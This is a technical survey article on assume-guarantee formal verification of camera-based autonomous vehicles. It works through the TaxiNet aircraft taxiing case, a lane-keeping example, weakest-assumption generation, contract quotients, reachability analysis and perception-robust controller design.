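# Assume-guarantee verification of vision-based autonomous systems

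## The closed loop and the rule for verifying it in two parts

A vision-based autonomous system is a vehicle that steers itself by camera. In the usual design, a neural network trained on example images turns each picture into an estimate of a few physical quantities, such as the distance from the centre of the lane. A controller then turns the estimate into a steering or braking command. Lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise controllers already work roughly like this. Engineers mostly check such systems by simulation and field tests. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), points out that these tests can handle the full-scale system but give no guarantee. Formal verification aims to provide one by writing down a mathematical model of the system and proving that the model never enters an unsafe state,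 or does so only with some small probability.

When the model includes a realistic camera and network, verifying the whole system in a single proof is mostly infeasible. Assume-guarantee verification splits the task into two parts. The first is a proof that the controller keeps the vehicle safe if the estimates satisfy a precisely stated condition. The second is a separate argument, which must show that the estimates from the camera and network satisfy that condition.

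### One turn of the loop

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, and several research groups have used it as a test case. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a network called TaxiNet takes the picture and returns the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centre line, in metres) and the heading error (the angle to that line, in degrees). *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses two safety limits from the team's industrial partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and it must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it, because a pilot or controller would find it hard to manoeuvre back from there.

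Four equations describe one turn of the loop, using the notation of *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | Equation | On the taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| Image formation | o = g(s, e) | The camera takes picture o of an aircraft in state s under conditions e |
| State estimation | ŝ = h(o) | TaxiNet turns the picture into an estimate ŝ of the state |
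| Control | u = π(ŝ) | The controller picks a steering command u from the estimate |
| Dynamics | s′ = f(s, u) | The aircraft rolls on to its next state s′ |

The state s holds the physical quantities that matter for safety, here the true cross-track and heading errors. Its true value is called the ground truth. The environment condition e covers everything else that changes the image, such as light, weather and skid marks on the concrete, so one state corresponds to many images. Peper and colleagues treat e as a random draw from an unknown distribution, which leads to statements about probability. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) treats e as any member of a set of conditions, which leads to statements that hold for every condition in the set. It relies on domain experts to list the factors that matter most.

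As a made-up example, suppose the aircraft is 3 metres to the right of the line and a low sun causes the network to estimate 1 metre. The controller steers gently left, as it should for an aircraft 1 metre off. But f starts from the true position, so the aircraft is still well to the right when the camera takes its next picture. One mistake may do no harm, because the next image gives a new estimate, but a run of mistakes in the same direction can carry the aircraft off the pavement. The network's accuracy on individual images is therefore not enough to determine whether the aircraft is safe.

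The loop can be split into two parts, the observer and the controller side. The observer is g followed by h, and maps a state s and a condition e to an estimate ŝ = h(g(s, e)). The controller side is π followed by f, and maps the true state and its estimate to the next state s′ = f(s, π(ŝ)). Only s and ŝ pass between the two parts. For TaxiNet, that means two numbers in each direction, whereas the image has 216,000 (360 by 200 pixels with three colour values each). The image stays inside the observer, so an analysis of the controller side doesn't need to include it.

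The controller side is then an ordinary control problem. Miao and colleagues list tools that can be used once the estimator has a known error bound, including Lyapunov analysis, which proves stability with an energy-like function of the state, and reachability analysis, which computes every state the system can reach. These tools are harder to apply to a loop that still contains the image. Some of them divide the state space into cells and, where the result for a cell is too loose, split that cell along its widest dimension. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that splitting a cell reduces the uncertainty directly when the controller reads the state, but that the effect is much less clear when the controller's input is pixels.

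The cut requires an explicit estimate ŝ. Some newer controllers don't produce one because they use a single network to map images directly to commands.

### The triple and the rule

A run of the loop is a sequence s₀, ŝ₀, s₁, ŝ₁, s₂, … that alternates between true states and estimates. A property is a set of allowed sequences, and a system satisfies the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. The safety property P for the taxiing aircraft allows exactly the sequences in which the true state never passes 8 metres or 35 degrees. An assumption A is also a property, such as the set of sequences in which each estimate is within 1 metre of the truth.

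M₁ is the controller side, M₂ is the observer, and M₁ ‖ M₂ is the two running together. Checking P on M₁ alone makes little sense, because a stream of sufficiently wrong estimates will steer almost any aircraft off the taxiway. The basic statement is therefore a triple (A, M, P), made up of an assumption, a component and a property. It is true if, for every component M′, whenever M ‖ M′ satisfies A, it also satisfies P. When A is "true", the assumption that allows everything, the triple means that M ‖ M′ satisfies P for every M′.

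Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply the simplest composition rule to the taxiing aircraft:

- if (A, M₁, P) holds,
- and (true, M₂, A) holds,
- then (true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P) holds.

The rule's conclusion follows in two steps. The observer M₂ is part of the loop M₁ ‖ M₂, so by the second premise the loop satisfies A. The controller side M₁ is also part of the loop, and since the loop satisfies A, it also satisfies P by the first premise. Both steps still hold if the loop is part of a larger system.

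The definition of the triple covers every possible partner. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) prove in *Learning to divide and conquer* that a single search is still enough to check it when the components have finitely many states. The search runs A, M and P side by side, with an extra error state that a run enters as soon as it breaks P. The triple holds exactly when no run reaches the error state. If some run did reach it, a partner that produces only that run's events would respect A while the system broke P, so the triple would be false. Conversely, if some partner respects A and the system still breaks P, it does so along a sequence that the search covers. A model checker, a program that explores all reachable states of a model, can therefore check the first premise, provided that the model of controller and vehicle is small enough to explore.

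### Why the feedback does not make the argument circular

Each estimate depends on the aircraft's position, which in turn depends on earlier estimates. Real networks add a further difficulty, because their accuracy can also depend on the position. TaxiNet has a fair chance of being right only while the taxiway is in the image. Keeping it there is the controller's job, which the controller can do only while TaxiNet's estimates are roughly right. One might therefore reasonably suspect that a two-part proof is circular, with each part assuming what the other has to prove.

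The rule avoids this circularity because the assumption in its second premise is simply "true". The observer M₂ must satisfy A whatever states it encounters, with this controller or any other. The argument about M₂ therefore does not depend on the argument about M₁, even though the two components affect each other in the loop.

Because A constrains joint sequences of true states and estimates, it can require good estimates only in some states. Requiring them everywhere would be hopeless. We can choose a region R of states inside the safety limits and define A as the condition that, if every state so far has been in R, the current estimate is within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the truth. Once the aircraft has left R, A allows any estimate, so a bad estimate from a picture of grass doesn't violate it. The proof then uses induction over time, entirely within the first premise, which is about the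 controller side. The aircraft starts in R. If it has been in R up to now, A bounds the error of the current estimate, and we must show from the equations for π and f that every estimate within that bound leads to a next state in R. If so, the aircraft never leaves R.

*Assumption Generation* constructs A so that it can rule out estimates in the sequence but never true states, because the vehicle determines the true state and the observer only reads it.

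Other rules really are circular, since each component's guarantee serves as the other's assumption, and they need more care. Suppose two machines are each specified to send a message once they have received one from the other. Both meet their specifications if they stay silent forever, so the specifications don't imply that a message will ever arrive. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport trace the difficulty to the conditional form of such promises: each machine has to meet its specification only as long as its surroundings meet theirs, and those surroundings include the other machine. Sound circular rules avoid this problem by using induction over time, over the formulas, or over both.

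### Why the observer is the hard half

The second premise, (true, M₂, A), now contains everything difficult about cameras and neural networks. *Assumption Generation* calls a formal check of this premise infeasible for the taxiing system, and Păsăreanu's slides for a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe it as "difficult (impossible?)".

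Verification is difficult partly because nobody can write down g, the function that gives the camera image from the aircraft's position, for an actual airport. Engineers have good equations for how an aircraft rolls along the ground, but the image also depends on the sun, wet patches, paint and the flaws of the particular lens. Some researchers build approximate models of the camera, which work within limits.

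The natural specification for the network is that it finds the centre line correctly, but it is unrealistic to define this in terms of pixel colours, as Mitra and colleagues remark of lane markings. It is easy to require that the estimated distance be close to the real distance. However, the real distance is not an input to the network. It has to come from a surveying instrument or a simulator that records where it placed the aircraft. The requirement we can state is therefore a relation between s and ŝ, while the network only maps o to ŝ.

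The size of the images and networks makes verification even harder. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 values. Proving properties of even simple networks is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. The networks in use can have millions or billions of parameters.

Finally, one can test listed conditions such as fog, rain and low sun, but no list will include every condition a vehicle will meet. *Closed-loop Analysis* assumes that the images in operation come from the same fixed distribution as the test images, and names relaxing this assumption as an open task. The assumption matters because error rates can change sharply with conditions. The error counts in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) show that TaxiNet makes far more mistakes on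 dark images than on bright ones, and Miao and colleagues give a simulated driving scene in bad weather where the detector misses the vehicle ahead altogether.

Tools for verifying neural networks take a set X of inputs and prove that every output on X falls in some set Y. For instance, one might prove that every image within a small pixel distance of a certain photograph gets the same estimate as that photograph. Such a result is useful, and it is easily confused with the second premise. But the second premise is harder to prove, because it is about h(g(s, e)) for all the relevant states and conditions, not about h alone. To derive it from a result about h, somebody has to show that X contains every image the camera can produce from those states under those conditions, and that Y contains only estimates acceptable for the state behind each image. Both depend on the world outside the network,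 so analyzing the network's parameters cannot establish them. Mitra and colleagues accordingly stress that requirements relating the estimate to the ground truth are not input-output contracts for the network, and that network verification tools cannot prove them.

### From parallel programs to neural networks

Assume-guarantee reasoning is much older than its application to vision-based systems. Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) addressed how to specify programs that run in parallel and can interfere with one another through shared storage or messages. Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985) brought modular reasoning to temporal logic, which expresses what holds always or eventually. Grumberg and Long's *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994) credits Pnueli with the triple and the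 two-premise pattern of proof. Grumberg and Long wanted to address the state explosion problem, in which the number of states of a system grows exponentially with the number of its parts. Checking the parts separately can help avoid this. For a long time people had to devise the assumptions by hand, which kept the method from being widely used. *Learning to divide and conquer* collects several years of work on algorithms that find the assumptions automatically.

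Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed using this approach on systems with neural networks in a white paper, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. They consider a car that must stop at a red light. P requires that whenever the light in the image is red, the speed falls to zero within 3 seconds. M₁ is the braking system with the vehicle, and its contract is that whenever the network's output is "red", the car stops within 3 seconds. M₂ is the network. To find its contract, they propose to group training images that lie close together and share a label, draw a ball around the centre of each group, and use a solver to check that the network gives every image in the ball that same label. The contract for M₂ is the set of balls that pass.

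They had already tried the ball method on the networks of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proved 177 regions safe, 125 of them against every wrong output and 52 against only particular wrong outputs. But each of those networks has 300 hidden units and only five numerical inputs, far fewer than a camera image has pixels. The white paper also acknowledges that the evidence covers only images inside the balls. The authors want monitors that detect images outside them and put the car into a fail-safe mode.

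Seven years later, Mitra and colleagues, including Păsăreanu, judged that a contract of this kind is guaranteed to hold but may not be enough to prove the system safe. In the traffic light example, an image of a red light taken through a dirty windscreen may lie outside every ball. The network's contract then permits any output, including "green". If the output is "green", the braking contract requires nothing, so the car can drive through the red light without violating either contract. M₂ also contains no camera, so the property covers a red light in the image but leaves open whether a red lamp at the junction produces such an image.

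I think the deeper fault is one of order, though the white paper itself contains a hint of the remedy.

The region contracts start from what a solver can prove about the network, and the controller's needs are considered only afterwards. But the same authors observe that a car can tolerate a green light mistaken for yellow, so safety may require much less than accurate perception, and only analyzing the controller can show how much less.

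Later work therefore starts with the controller and derives the observer errors that the vehicle can tolerate. Ideally, this gives the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the observer that still keeps the system safe. The assumption must then be made testable with data, either as a bound on the error at each state or as probabilities of each kind of error. The real observer is checked against it using a model of the camera or labelled images, along with a search for conditions under which the assumption fails. The observer has to be tested again for a new airport or season. No ground truth is available in operation, so a monitor has to check for violations using the estimates and the vehicle's other signals.

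## Working out how much perception error the controller can tolerate

An engineer can analyse the controller before anyone has trained a network. The engineer first assumes that every estimate is right. If the vehicle can still leave the safe region, better perception won't help, and the problem is in the control law, the vehicle or the safety limit. If the vehicle stays safe, the engineer can work out how wrong the estimates can be before it could leave the safe region.

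### A lane-keeping car

Take a made-up car that must stay within 0.9 metres of the centre of its lane. Its state s is its offset from the centre in metres, positive to the right. On each turn of the loop the controller moves the car back by half of the estimated offset, while wind and the slope of the road push it sideways by a distance d of at most 0.3 metres in either direction:

s′ = s − 0.5ŝ + d, with |d| ≤ 0.3.

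With perfect perception ŝ equals s, so s′ = 0.5s + d. A car that starts the turn 0.9 metres out ends it at most 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75 metres out, so the controller passes. A controller that corrected only a fifth of the offset would fail even with perfect perception, because the car could go from 0.9 metres out to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.02 metres out.

Now let the estimate be wrong by e, so that ŝ = s + e and s′ = 0.5s − 0.5e + d. The simplest requirement is a uniform error bound, a single number ε that |e| must never exceed. In the worst case all three terms push the car the same way, so it stays safe if

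0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5ε + 0.3 ≤ 0.9,

which allows ε to be at most 0.3 metres.

The uniform bound comes from the case where the car is at the edge of the lane. A car nearer the middle can tolerate a larger error. Replacing 0.9 by |s| on the left-hand side gives a bound that depends on the state, ε(s) = 1.2 − |s|. At the centre of the lane, this allows an error of 1.2 metres, four times the uniform bound.

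Even the state-dependent bound rules out harmless errors, because it treats both directions alike. If the car is far to the right and the network underestimates the offset, the controller steers back too little. If the network overestimates it, the controller steers back too hard, but towards the middle. To use this, we can drop the absolute values. The car survives every possible push exactly when −0.6 ≤ s − 0.5ŝ ≤ 0.6, which is the same as

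2s − 1.2 ≤ ŝ ≤ 2s + 1.2.

At s = 0.9 the estimate may lie anywhere between 0.6 and 3.0, so the network may underestimate the offset by at most 0.3 metres but overestimate it by up to 2.1 metres. If the estimate is 3.0, the controller moves the car 1.5 metres left, to −0.6, and the strongest push to the left then takes it to −0.9, just inside the limit.

| True offset s (m) | Uniform bound on the error (m) | Bound 1.2 − \|s\| (m) | All safe estimates (m) | Errors they allow (m) |
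|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.3 | ±1.2 | −1.2 to 1.2 | −1.2 to +1.2 |
| 0.3 | ±0.3 | ±0.9 | −0.6 to 1.8 | −0.9 to +1.5 |
| 0.6 | ±0.3 | ±0.6 | 0 to 2.4 | −0.6 to +1.8 |
| 0.9 | ±0.3 | ±0.3 | 0.6 to 3.0 | −0.3 to +2.1 |

The interval of safe estimates is the weakest assumption for this car. As long as every estimate falls inside it, the car ends each turn within 0.9 metres of the centre, and the same condition applies on the next turn. If an estimate falls outside it, some push can take the car over the limit on that turn.

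This calculation was short because the car can recover from every position in the safe region, which many vehicles can't do. For example, a car may still be in its lane but pointing so sharply at the verge that no steering will keep it on the road. Looking one turn ahead isn't enough in such cases, so the analysis has to find the states from which the vehicle can't recover and rule out the estimates that lead to them.

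### The weakest assumption for a finite model

In *Assumption Generation*, Păsăreanu and colleagues automate this search for models with finitely many states by adapting an algorithm that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002 for ordinary software components. The model is a labelled transition system, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an action. For a vehicle, the actions are estimates, steering commands and updates of the true state.

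A toy example shows how the algorithm works. A road has a ditch on its right, and the car can be in the centre, at the edge, on the soft verge or in the ditch. It starts in the centre. The network outputs either "centre" or "edge". The controller drives straight on after "centre" and steers left after "edge".

| True position | After the estimate "centre" | After the estimate "edge" |
|---|---|---|
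| Centre | stays in the centre or drifts to the edge | stays in the centre |
| Edge | rolls onto the verge | returns to the centre |
| Verge | slides into the ditch before the next picture | slides into the ditch before the next picture |

With perfect perception, this car is safe. It sometimes drifts to the edge, but it always steers back before reaching the verge. The algorithm then finds the weakest assumption in six steps.

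1. **Compose the model with the error automaton.** This adds the error state, which a run enters here when the car lands in the ditch.
2. **Hide the other actions.** Steering commands become silent steps. Only the true positions and the estimates keep their labels, because only they pass between the controller side and the observer.
3. **Propagate the error backward.** A state becomes an error state if a silent step, or an update of the true position, leads from it to an error. The car on the verge slides into the ditch by a silent step, so being on the verge becomes an error. The update "verge" leads there, so the moment just before that update becomes an error too. This is the moment just after a car at the edge has received the estimate "centre". The propagation stops here, because the arrow into this moment carries an estimate.
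4. **Determinize.** One estimate can lead to several places. In the centre, the estimate "centre" leaves the car where it is or lets it drift to the edge. The algorithm merges such places into a set, so that each sequence of labels leads to exactly one set. A set that contains an error counts as an error as a whole, because the sequence no longer guarantees safety. In the toy, the next position update separates the two places again and no harm comes of the merger.
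5. **Complete the system.** Some actions have no arrow in some states, such as an update from the centre straight to the verge. The algorithm adds arrows for them that lead to a new sink state, where everything is allowed. The car never does these things, so the assumption has no reason to forbid them.
6. **Remove the error state** and every arrow into it.

Under this result, the only error the network must avoid is estimating "centre" when the car is at the edge. It can mistake the centre for the edge any number of times.

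The 2002 algorithm propagated errors backward only over silent steps. In the toy example, it would allow the fatal estimate at the edge and then forbid the position update "verge", but a network can't prevent the accident by not reading the car's position. Propagating errors backward over position updates as well moves the restriction back to the estimate.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that, for this kind of loop, an observer satisfies the resulting assumption if and only if the loop is safe. If the observer satisfies the assumption, the loop is safe by the first premise of the composition rule. Conversely, suppose the observer can take part in a sequence the assumption forbids. That sequence ends in an estimate after which the vehicle can reach the error state through position updates and silent steps alone. The observer can't block those updates, so the loop has an unsafe run.

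### The taxiing aircraft

In their case study, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into left, centre and right bands, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the centreline. They divide the heading into straight, turned left and turned right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The controller can command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft starts in the centre band, pointing straight ahead. The controller and the aircraft form a model with 99 states and 155 transitions. The model checker LTSA finds no error in this model when perception is perfect.

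They then let the estimates take any value and run the algorithm. Its output before the completion step lists the fatal estimates for each true state, from which they extract what they call local specifications. For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and has turned more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network must return one of three combinations: right band and turned right, right band and straight, or centre band and turned right. Only the first is correct, but the other two are harmless because the controller turns left after all three.

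The nine possible estimates fall into three groups of three, one for each command. Every specification in the list treats the estimates within a group the same way, so we can write the full set of specifications as a short table of commands.

| True band and heading | Commands that the estimate may trigger |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight | any |
| Centre, turned left | straight, right |
| Centre, turned right | straight, left |
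| Left, straight | straight, right |
| Right, straight | straight, left |
| Left, turned left | right |
| Right, turned right | left |

The model never reaches the remaining two combinations, left band turned right and right band turned left.

Checking a local specification requires only single labelled images, whereas checking the full assumption requires image sequences. The local specifications are also at least as strict as the assumption, so a network that meets all of them keeps the modelled aircraft safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest also using the specifications in training, where any estimate in the permitted set would count as correct, but they leave this to future work. Their industrial partner was already using the specifications to draw up requirements for the network.

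A monitor has no access to ground truth, so Păsăreanu and colleagues build another version of the assumption for it, defined only over estimates, by hiding the true states along with the commands. Hiding actions can only make the assumption stricter, and sometimes it leaves no sequence of estimates that guarantees safety.

The toy road shows how strict the estimates-only assumption can become. After one "centre" estimate, the car may be in the centre or may have drifted to the edge, where another "centre" estimate would lead to failure. The assumption must therefore forbid two "centre" estimates in a row, so even a car that drives down the middle of the road with a perfect network violates it on the second turn.

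The taxiing model avoids this collapse. The estimates-only assumption stays small even when the bands become narrow:

| Cross-track bands | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

Păsăreanu and colleagues take these sizes as a sign that the assumptions make efficient monitors. However, going from 51 bands to 101 doubles the assumption's size but multiplies the time by 28.

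The assumption is small because, from a known start, each command takes the modelled aircraft to exactly one next state. The estimates determine the commands and the commands determine the true state, so the monitor can work out where the aircraft is without any ground truth. The assumption therefore has one state for each state the aircraft can reach, seven with 3 bands and 301 with 101. The monitor code printed with the case study tracks the aircraft this way. This limits what the monitor can do, because a real aircraft meets wind and wet concrete, and after a while its position will no longer match the monitor's record. The monitor's safety guarantee therefore holds for the discrete model, which Păsăreanu and colleagues assume and do not derive from the physics of the aircraft.

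They also calculated how often the monitor would stop the aircraft. They ran the network on 11,108 images to measure how often it returns each estimate in each true state, then put these rates into a model for PRISM, a program that computes probabilities of events in random systems. They confirmed with PRISM that the monitored system never breaks either safety limit. The probability of a stop tends to 1 as the run gets longer for both networks they tried, but much more slowly for the more accurate one.

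These probabilities are plotted as curves, but the error rates printed alongside the model allow a rough calculation. When the aircraft is in the centre band and pointing straight ahead, 29 per cent of estimates trigger a needless right turn. In the state that follows, 26 per cent of estimates are unsafe. Following every path in this way gives an average of about 15 estimates before the monitor stops the aircraft. One move in the three-band model can carry the aircraft a whole band sideways, so each estimate represents far more time than one camera frame. Even so, the monitor makes this combination of network and controller safe mainly by stopping the aircraft often.

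### Deriving the requirement from contracts

*Assumption Generation* works on a model of the controller and the vehicle, but an engineer often has only specifications, perhaps because another company builds the controller. *Pacti* (2023) describes a method and tool for this situation. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) lists the tool as an open-source Python package. Each component has a contract, a pair of assumptions and guarantees. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) compares a contract to a datasheet, where the stated performance holds only under certain operating conditions.

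Pacti's quotient operation takes the contract for the whole system and the contract for the part that exists, and returns a contract for the part that is missing. As Mitra and colleagues point out, dividing the system contract by the controller's contract gives the requirement on perception. Let the system contract have assumptions a and guarantees g, and let the existing part have assumptions a′ and guarantees g′. The quotient then has

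- assumptions: a ∧ (¬a′ ∨ g′)
- guarantees: (a′ ∧ g) ∨ ¬a ∨ (a′ ∧ ¬g′)

The missing part may assume that the system's operating conditions hold and that the existing part meets its guarantee whenever its own assumptions hold. When both are true, the last two options in the missing part's guarantee are false, and a′ ∧ g remains. The missing part must therefore satisfy the existing part's assumptions and make the system-level guarantee true.

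We can try this by hand on the lane-keeping car. The system contract assumes |d| ≤ 0.3 and guarantees |s′| ≤ 0.9. The controller side reads ŝ and d and outputs s and s′. It assumes nothing and guarantees that |s| ≤ 0.9 at the start of the turn and that s′ = s − 0.5ŝ + d. The missing part reads s and outputs ŝ. It doesn't control d, so it must ensure |s′| ≤ 0.9 for every push the system contract allows. Eliminating s′ and d leaves 2s − 1.2 ≤ ŝ ≤ 2s + 1.2, the same interval as before.

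The exact quotient is the least restrictive contract that works, but its formulas can contain variables that the missing part neither reads nor sets. Pacti removes them by strengthening the contract, so the resulting requirement can be stricter than necessary. In the example, the region |s| ≤ 0.9 also had to be supplied as a starting point. A quotient over a single turn would not reveal if the car couldn't recover from part of that region, but the backward search through a finite model would.

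### Worst-case errors in continuous motion

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats position and heading as continuous, rather than having the aircraft jump between three bands, and determines which starting states are safe under the worst possible errors. Its method, RoVer-CoRe, takes as inputs a fixed controller π, equations of motion f and a bound on the error of each estimated quantity. The estimate is x̂ = x + e, where x is the true state and e may take any value within the bounds at any moment.

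Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a value V for every state and time. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative once the failure has happened. V is the smallest value that l takes from now until the end of the time horizon, if the errors and disturbances are as harmful as they can be. A positive V means that the vehicle stays safe whatever the errors within the bounds. The computation runs backward from the end of the horizon, where V equals l. At each small step back it looks, at every point of a grid of states, for the disturbance and error that lower V fastest:

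min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d).

The standard version of the method also searches for the best control, which assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues avoid this assumption by fixing the controller in advance and treating estimation error as another disturbance. If the controller is simple, the minimum over e has an exact solution. If it is a neural network, they first compute a range containing every command it could give at each state, then take the worst command in that range. The proof remains valid, but the method may classify some safe states as unsafe.

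Their taxiing example differs from the one above. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, must stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds, and turns at a rate of tan(−0.013p̂ − 0.44θ̂), where p̂ is the estimated cross-track error and θ̂ the estimated heading error. To set the error bounds, they run the network on simulated runway images and choose bounds wide enough to contain a given share of the observed errors. They can prove the aircraft safe from its starting point with bounds that contain up to 99.68 per cent of the errors, but the original controller is unsafe with bounds that contain 99.7 per cent.

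So the controller can tolerate errors almost as large as the largest in the test set. The remaining 0.32 per cent of estimates still matter because a run contains many images. At a hypothetical ten images per second, a 20-second run produces 200 estimates. If these errors were independent, nearly half of all runs would include at least one estimate outside the bounds. One such estimate need not cause an accident, but the proof does not cover a run that contains one.

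Lin and colleagues then vary the two gains, the factors by which the controller multiplies the estimates, and find controllers that are safe at 99.7 per cent. Too large a gain on the cross-track error makes the aircraft over-correct when it misjudges its position. Too large a gain on the heading error can leave it drifting off course while its estimates show it aligned with the line. The lane-keeping car has a similar optimum. If its controller corrects the whole estimated offset instead of half, s′ = −e + d, and the uniform error bound rises from 0.3 to 0.6 metres. Correcting more than the whole offset lowers the bound again. Retuning a controller usually takes much less work than halving a network's errors.

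The method's second example is a lunar rover that navigates among obstacles at 1 metre per second. It estimates its movement from camera images, and Lin and colleagues assume that in the dark its position error grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction and its heading error by up to 0.02 radians per second. Switching on the headlights resets these errors to zero but uses energy. For each state they compute how long the rover can drive in the dark before it could reach a state that is unsafe even with the lights on. These times give a schedule for switching on the lights only when necessary. They compare a conventional planner with a neural network trained to imitate it. With the network, the rover must switch on its lights slightly earlier, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the computed ranges of its commands are wider than the true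 ones.

Simulations of 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid state missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found, because random errors seldom occur in the most harmful order. NNV, a widely used verification tool, propagates sets of states forward through the equations. On a simpler rover problem, its unsafe sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from the worst-case analysis, and the gap grew with the time horizon as approximation errors accumulated.

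The drawback of this method is that its grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and four need a hundred million, which the rover computation already used. Lin and colleagues name better scalability as future work. They also apply the same error bound at every position. They note that one can always choose a bound large enough to contain all errors, but a bound that covers the worst place on the runway is looser than necessary everywhere else.

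### Designing the controller around a known error

RoVer-CoRe judges a finished controller. A designer can also start from an error bound and build a controller that copes with it.

One method uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. The controller may choose only commands that keep h from falling faster than αh, where α is a positive constant. As the vehicle approaches the boundary, the allowed rate of fall shrinks to zero, so the vehicle never crosses. But the rule depends on the true state, and the controller has only an estimate. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) strengthens the rule so that each command must satisfy it for every true state compatible with the estimate.

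Suppose a car's controller sets its sideways speed u directly, and let h = 0.9 − s for the right-hand limit. The ordinary rule is u ≤ α(0.9 − s). If the controller knows s only to within ε, it must allow for s = ŝ + ε and obey

u ≤ α(0.9 − ŝ − ε).

The car must behave as if the edge of the safe region were ε closer. The left-hand limit similarly gives u ≥ −α(0.9 + ŝ − ε). If ε exceeds 0.9 metres, no speed satisfies both conditions. Lin and colleagues note more generally that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist, depending on the size of the error bound.

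In most vehicles the effect of a command also depends on the state, so the uncertainty grows with the size of the command. The condition then includes a term in the magnitude of u and becomes a second-order cone constraint. The problem remains convex, so a controller can solve it reliably while driving. The error bound must be supplied separately. The 2020 paper relates the worst-case error of a learned estimator to how densely the training data cover the states, and *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes the resulting guarantee as one for static, bounded errors. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to images unlike the training data.

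In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) design the route and the controller together, taking as given an error bound that varies with the state. A pretrained vision network, DINOv2, turns each 512 by 512 pixel camera image into a list of features, and a small learned map compresses the features to a few numbers that should be a linear function of the state. To get the error bound, they measure how far these numbers deviate from that function on calibration images and fit a polynomial that lies above most of the deviations.

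The planner then searches for a nominal route and a rule that uses all past measurements to correct deviations from it. For each safety constraint and time step, it adds up the largest effects that past disturbances and perception errors could have, and requires the nominal route to stay at least that far from the limit. The guarantee requires that the disturbances are bounded, the equations of motion are smooth, the error from linearising them is bounded, and the perception error stays below the fitted polynomial.

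Because the bound depends on the state, the planner can avoid places where the perception error could be large. In a simulated car park with an overhead camera, Leeman and colleagues covered the middle of the scene with an almost opaque patch. Their planner routes the car around the patch, while a planner that assumes perfect observations routes it through, which makes the estimate of the car's position much less certain. None of the methods above chooses a route to reduce perception error, because each takes the route or the control law as fixed, or tries only to stay inside the safe region.

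Leeman and colleagues ran each controller 50 times from each of 15 starting states, for a total of 750 runs per controller. With their controller, the car violated a constraint in 1.6 per cent of runs, compared with 6.5 per cent for the planner that assumes perfect observations and 56 per cent for one that seeks good views but keeps no safety margin. A simulated quadrotor with an onboard camera violated no constraints, and a small wheeled robot stayed inside its predicted region in all three runs in an office.

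The theorem rules out violations, so in those 1.6 per cent of runs either one of its assumptions failed or the computed plan did not quite meet its conditions. The error bound is a likely cause. With 50 calibration points it covered 91.4 per cent of 500 randomly chosen test states, and with 500 points, 99 per cent. Using 1,500 points brought no further improvement. The fit allows some deviations above the polynomial to keep a single outlier from inflating the bound for a whole area.

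### When the requirement is out of reach

All of these methods can return a requirement that no observer can meet. In the lane-keeping example, if pushes can reach a distance D, the uniform error bound is 0.9 − 2D metres, which falls from 0.3 to zero as D rises from 0.3 to 0.45. At D = 0.5, a car at the right-hand limit needs an estimate between 1.0 and 2.6 metres, which excludes the true value of 0.9. An accurate network would then be unsafe, although a suitably biased one would be safe. The solution here is to change the controller, and the check with perfect perception would have revealed the fault at the start.

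A requirement can also fail because the images don't contain enough information. If mud covers the original car's lens, the camera produces the same image at both edges of the lane, so the network returns the same estimate. But the car needs an estimate of at least 0.6 at the right-hand limit and at most −0.6 at the left-hand limit. No single estimate can satisfy both, so more training can't help. More generally, the intervals of safe estimates for two positions overlap only if the positions are at most 1.2 metres apart. If an environmental condition makes two positions further apart than that look identical, no network can meet the requirement. The engineer must then exclude the condition from the operational design domain, add another sensor or use earlier images.

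In the usual case, the network meets the requirement most of the time but not always. In the taxiing case study, the printed rates imply that the estimates are safe 74 per cent of the time when the aircraft is on the right and has turned right. The specification for that state requires 100 per cent, so the second premise of the composition rule is false for this network. A better network would fail less often, but a single unsafe estimate under any condition would still make the premise false.

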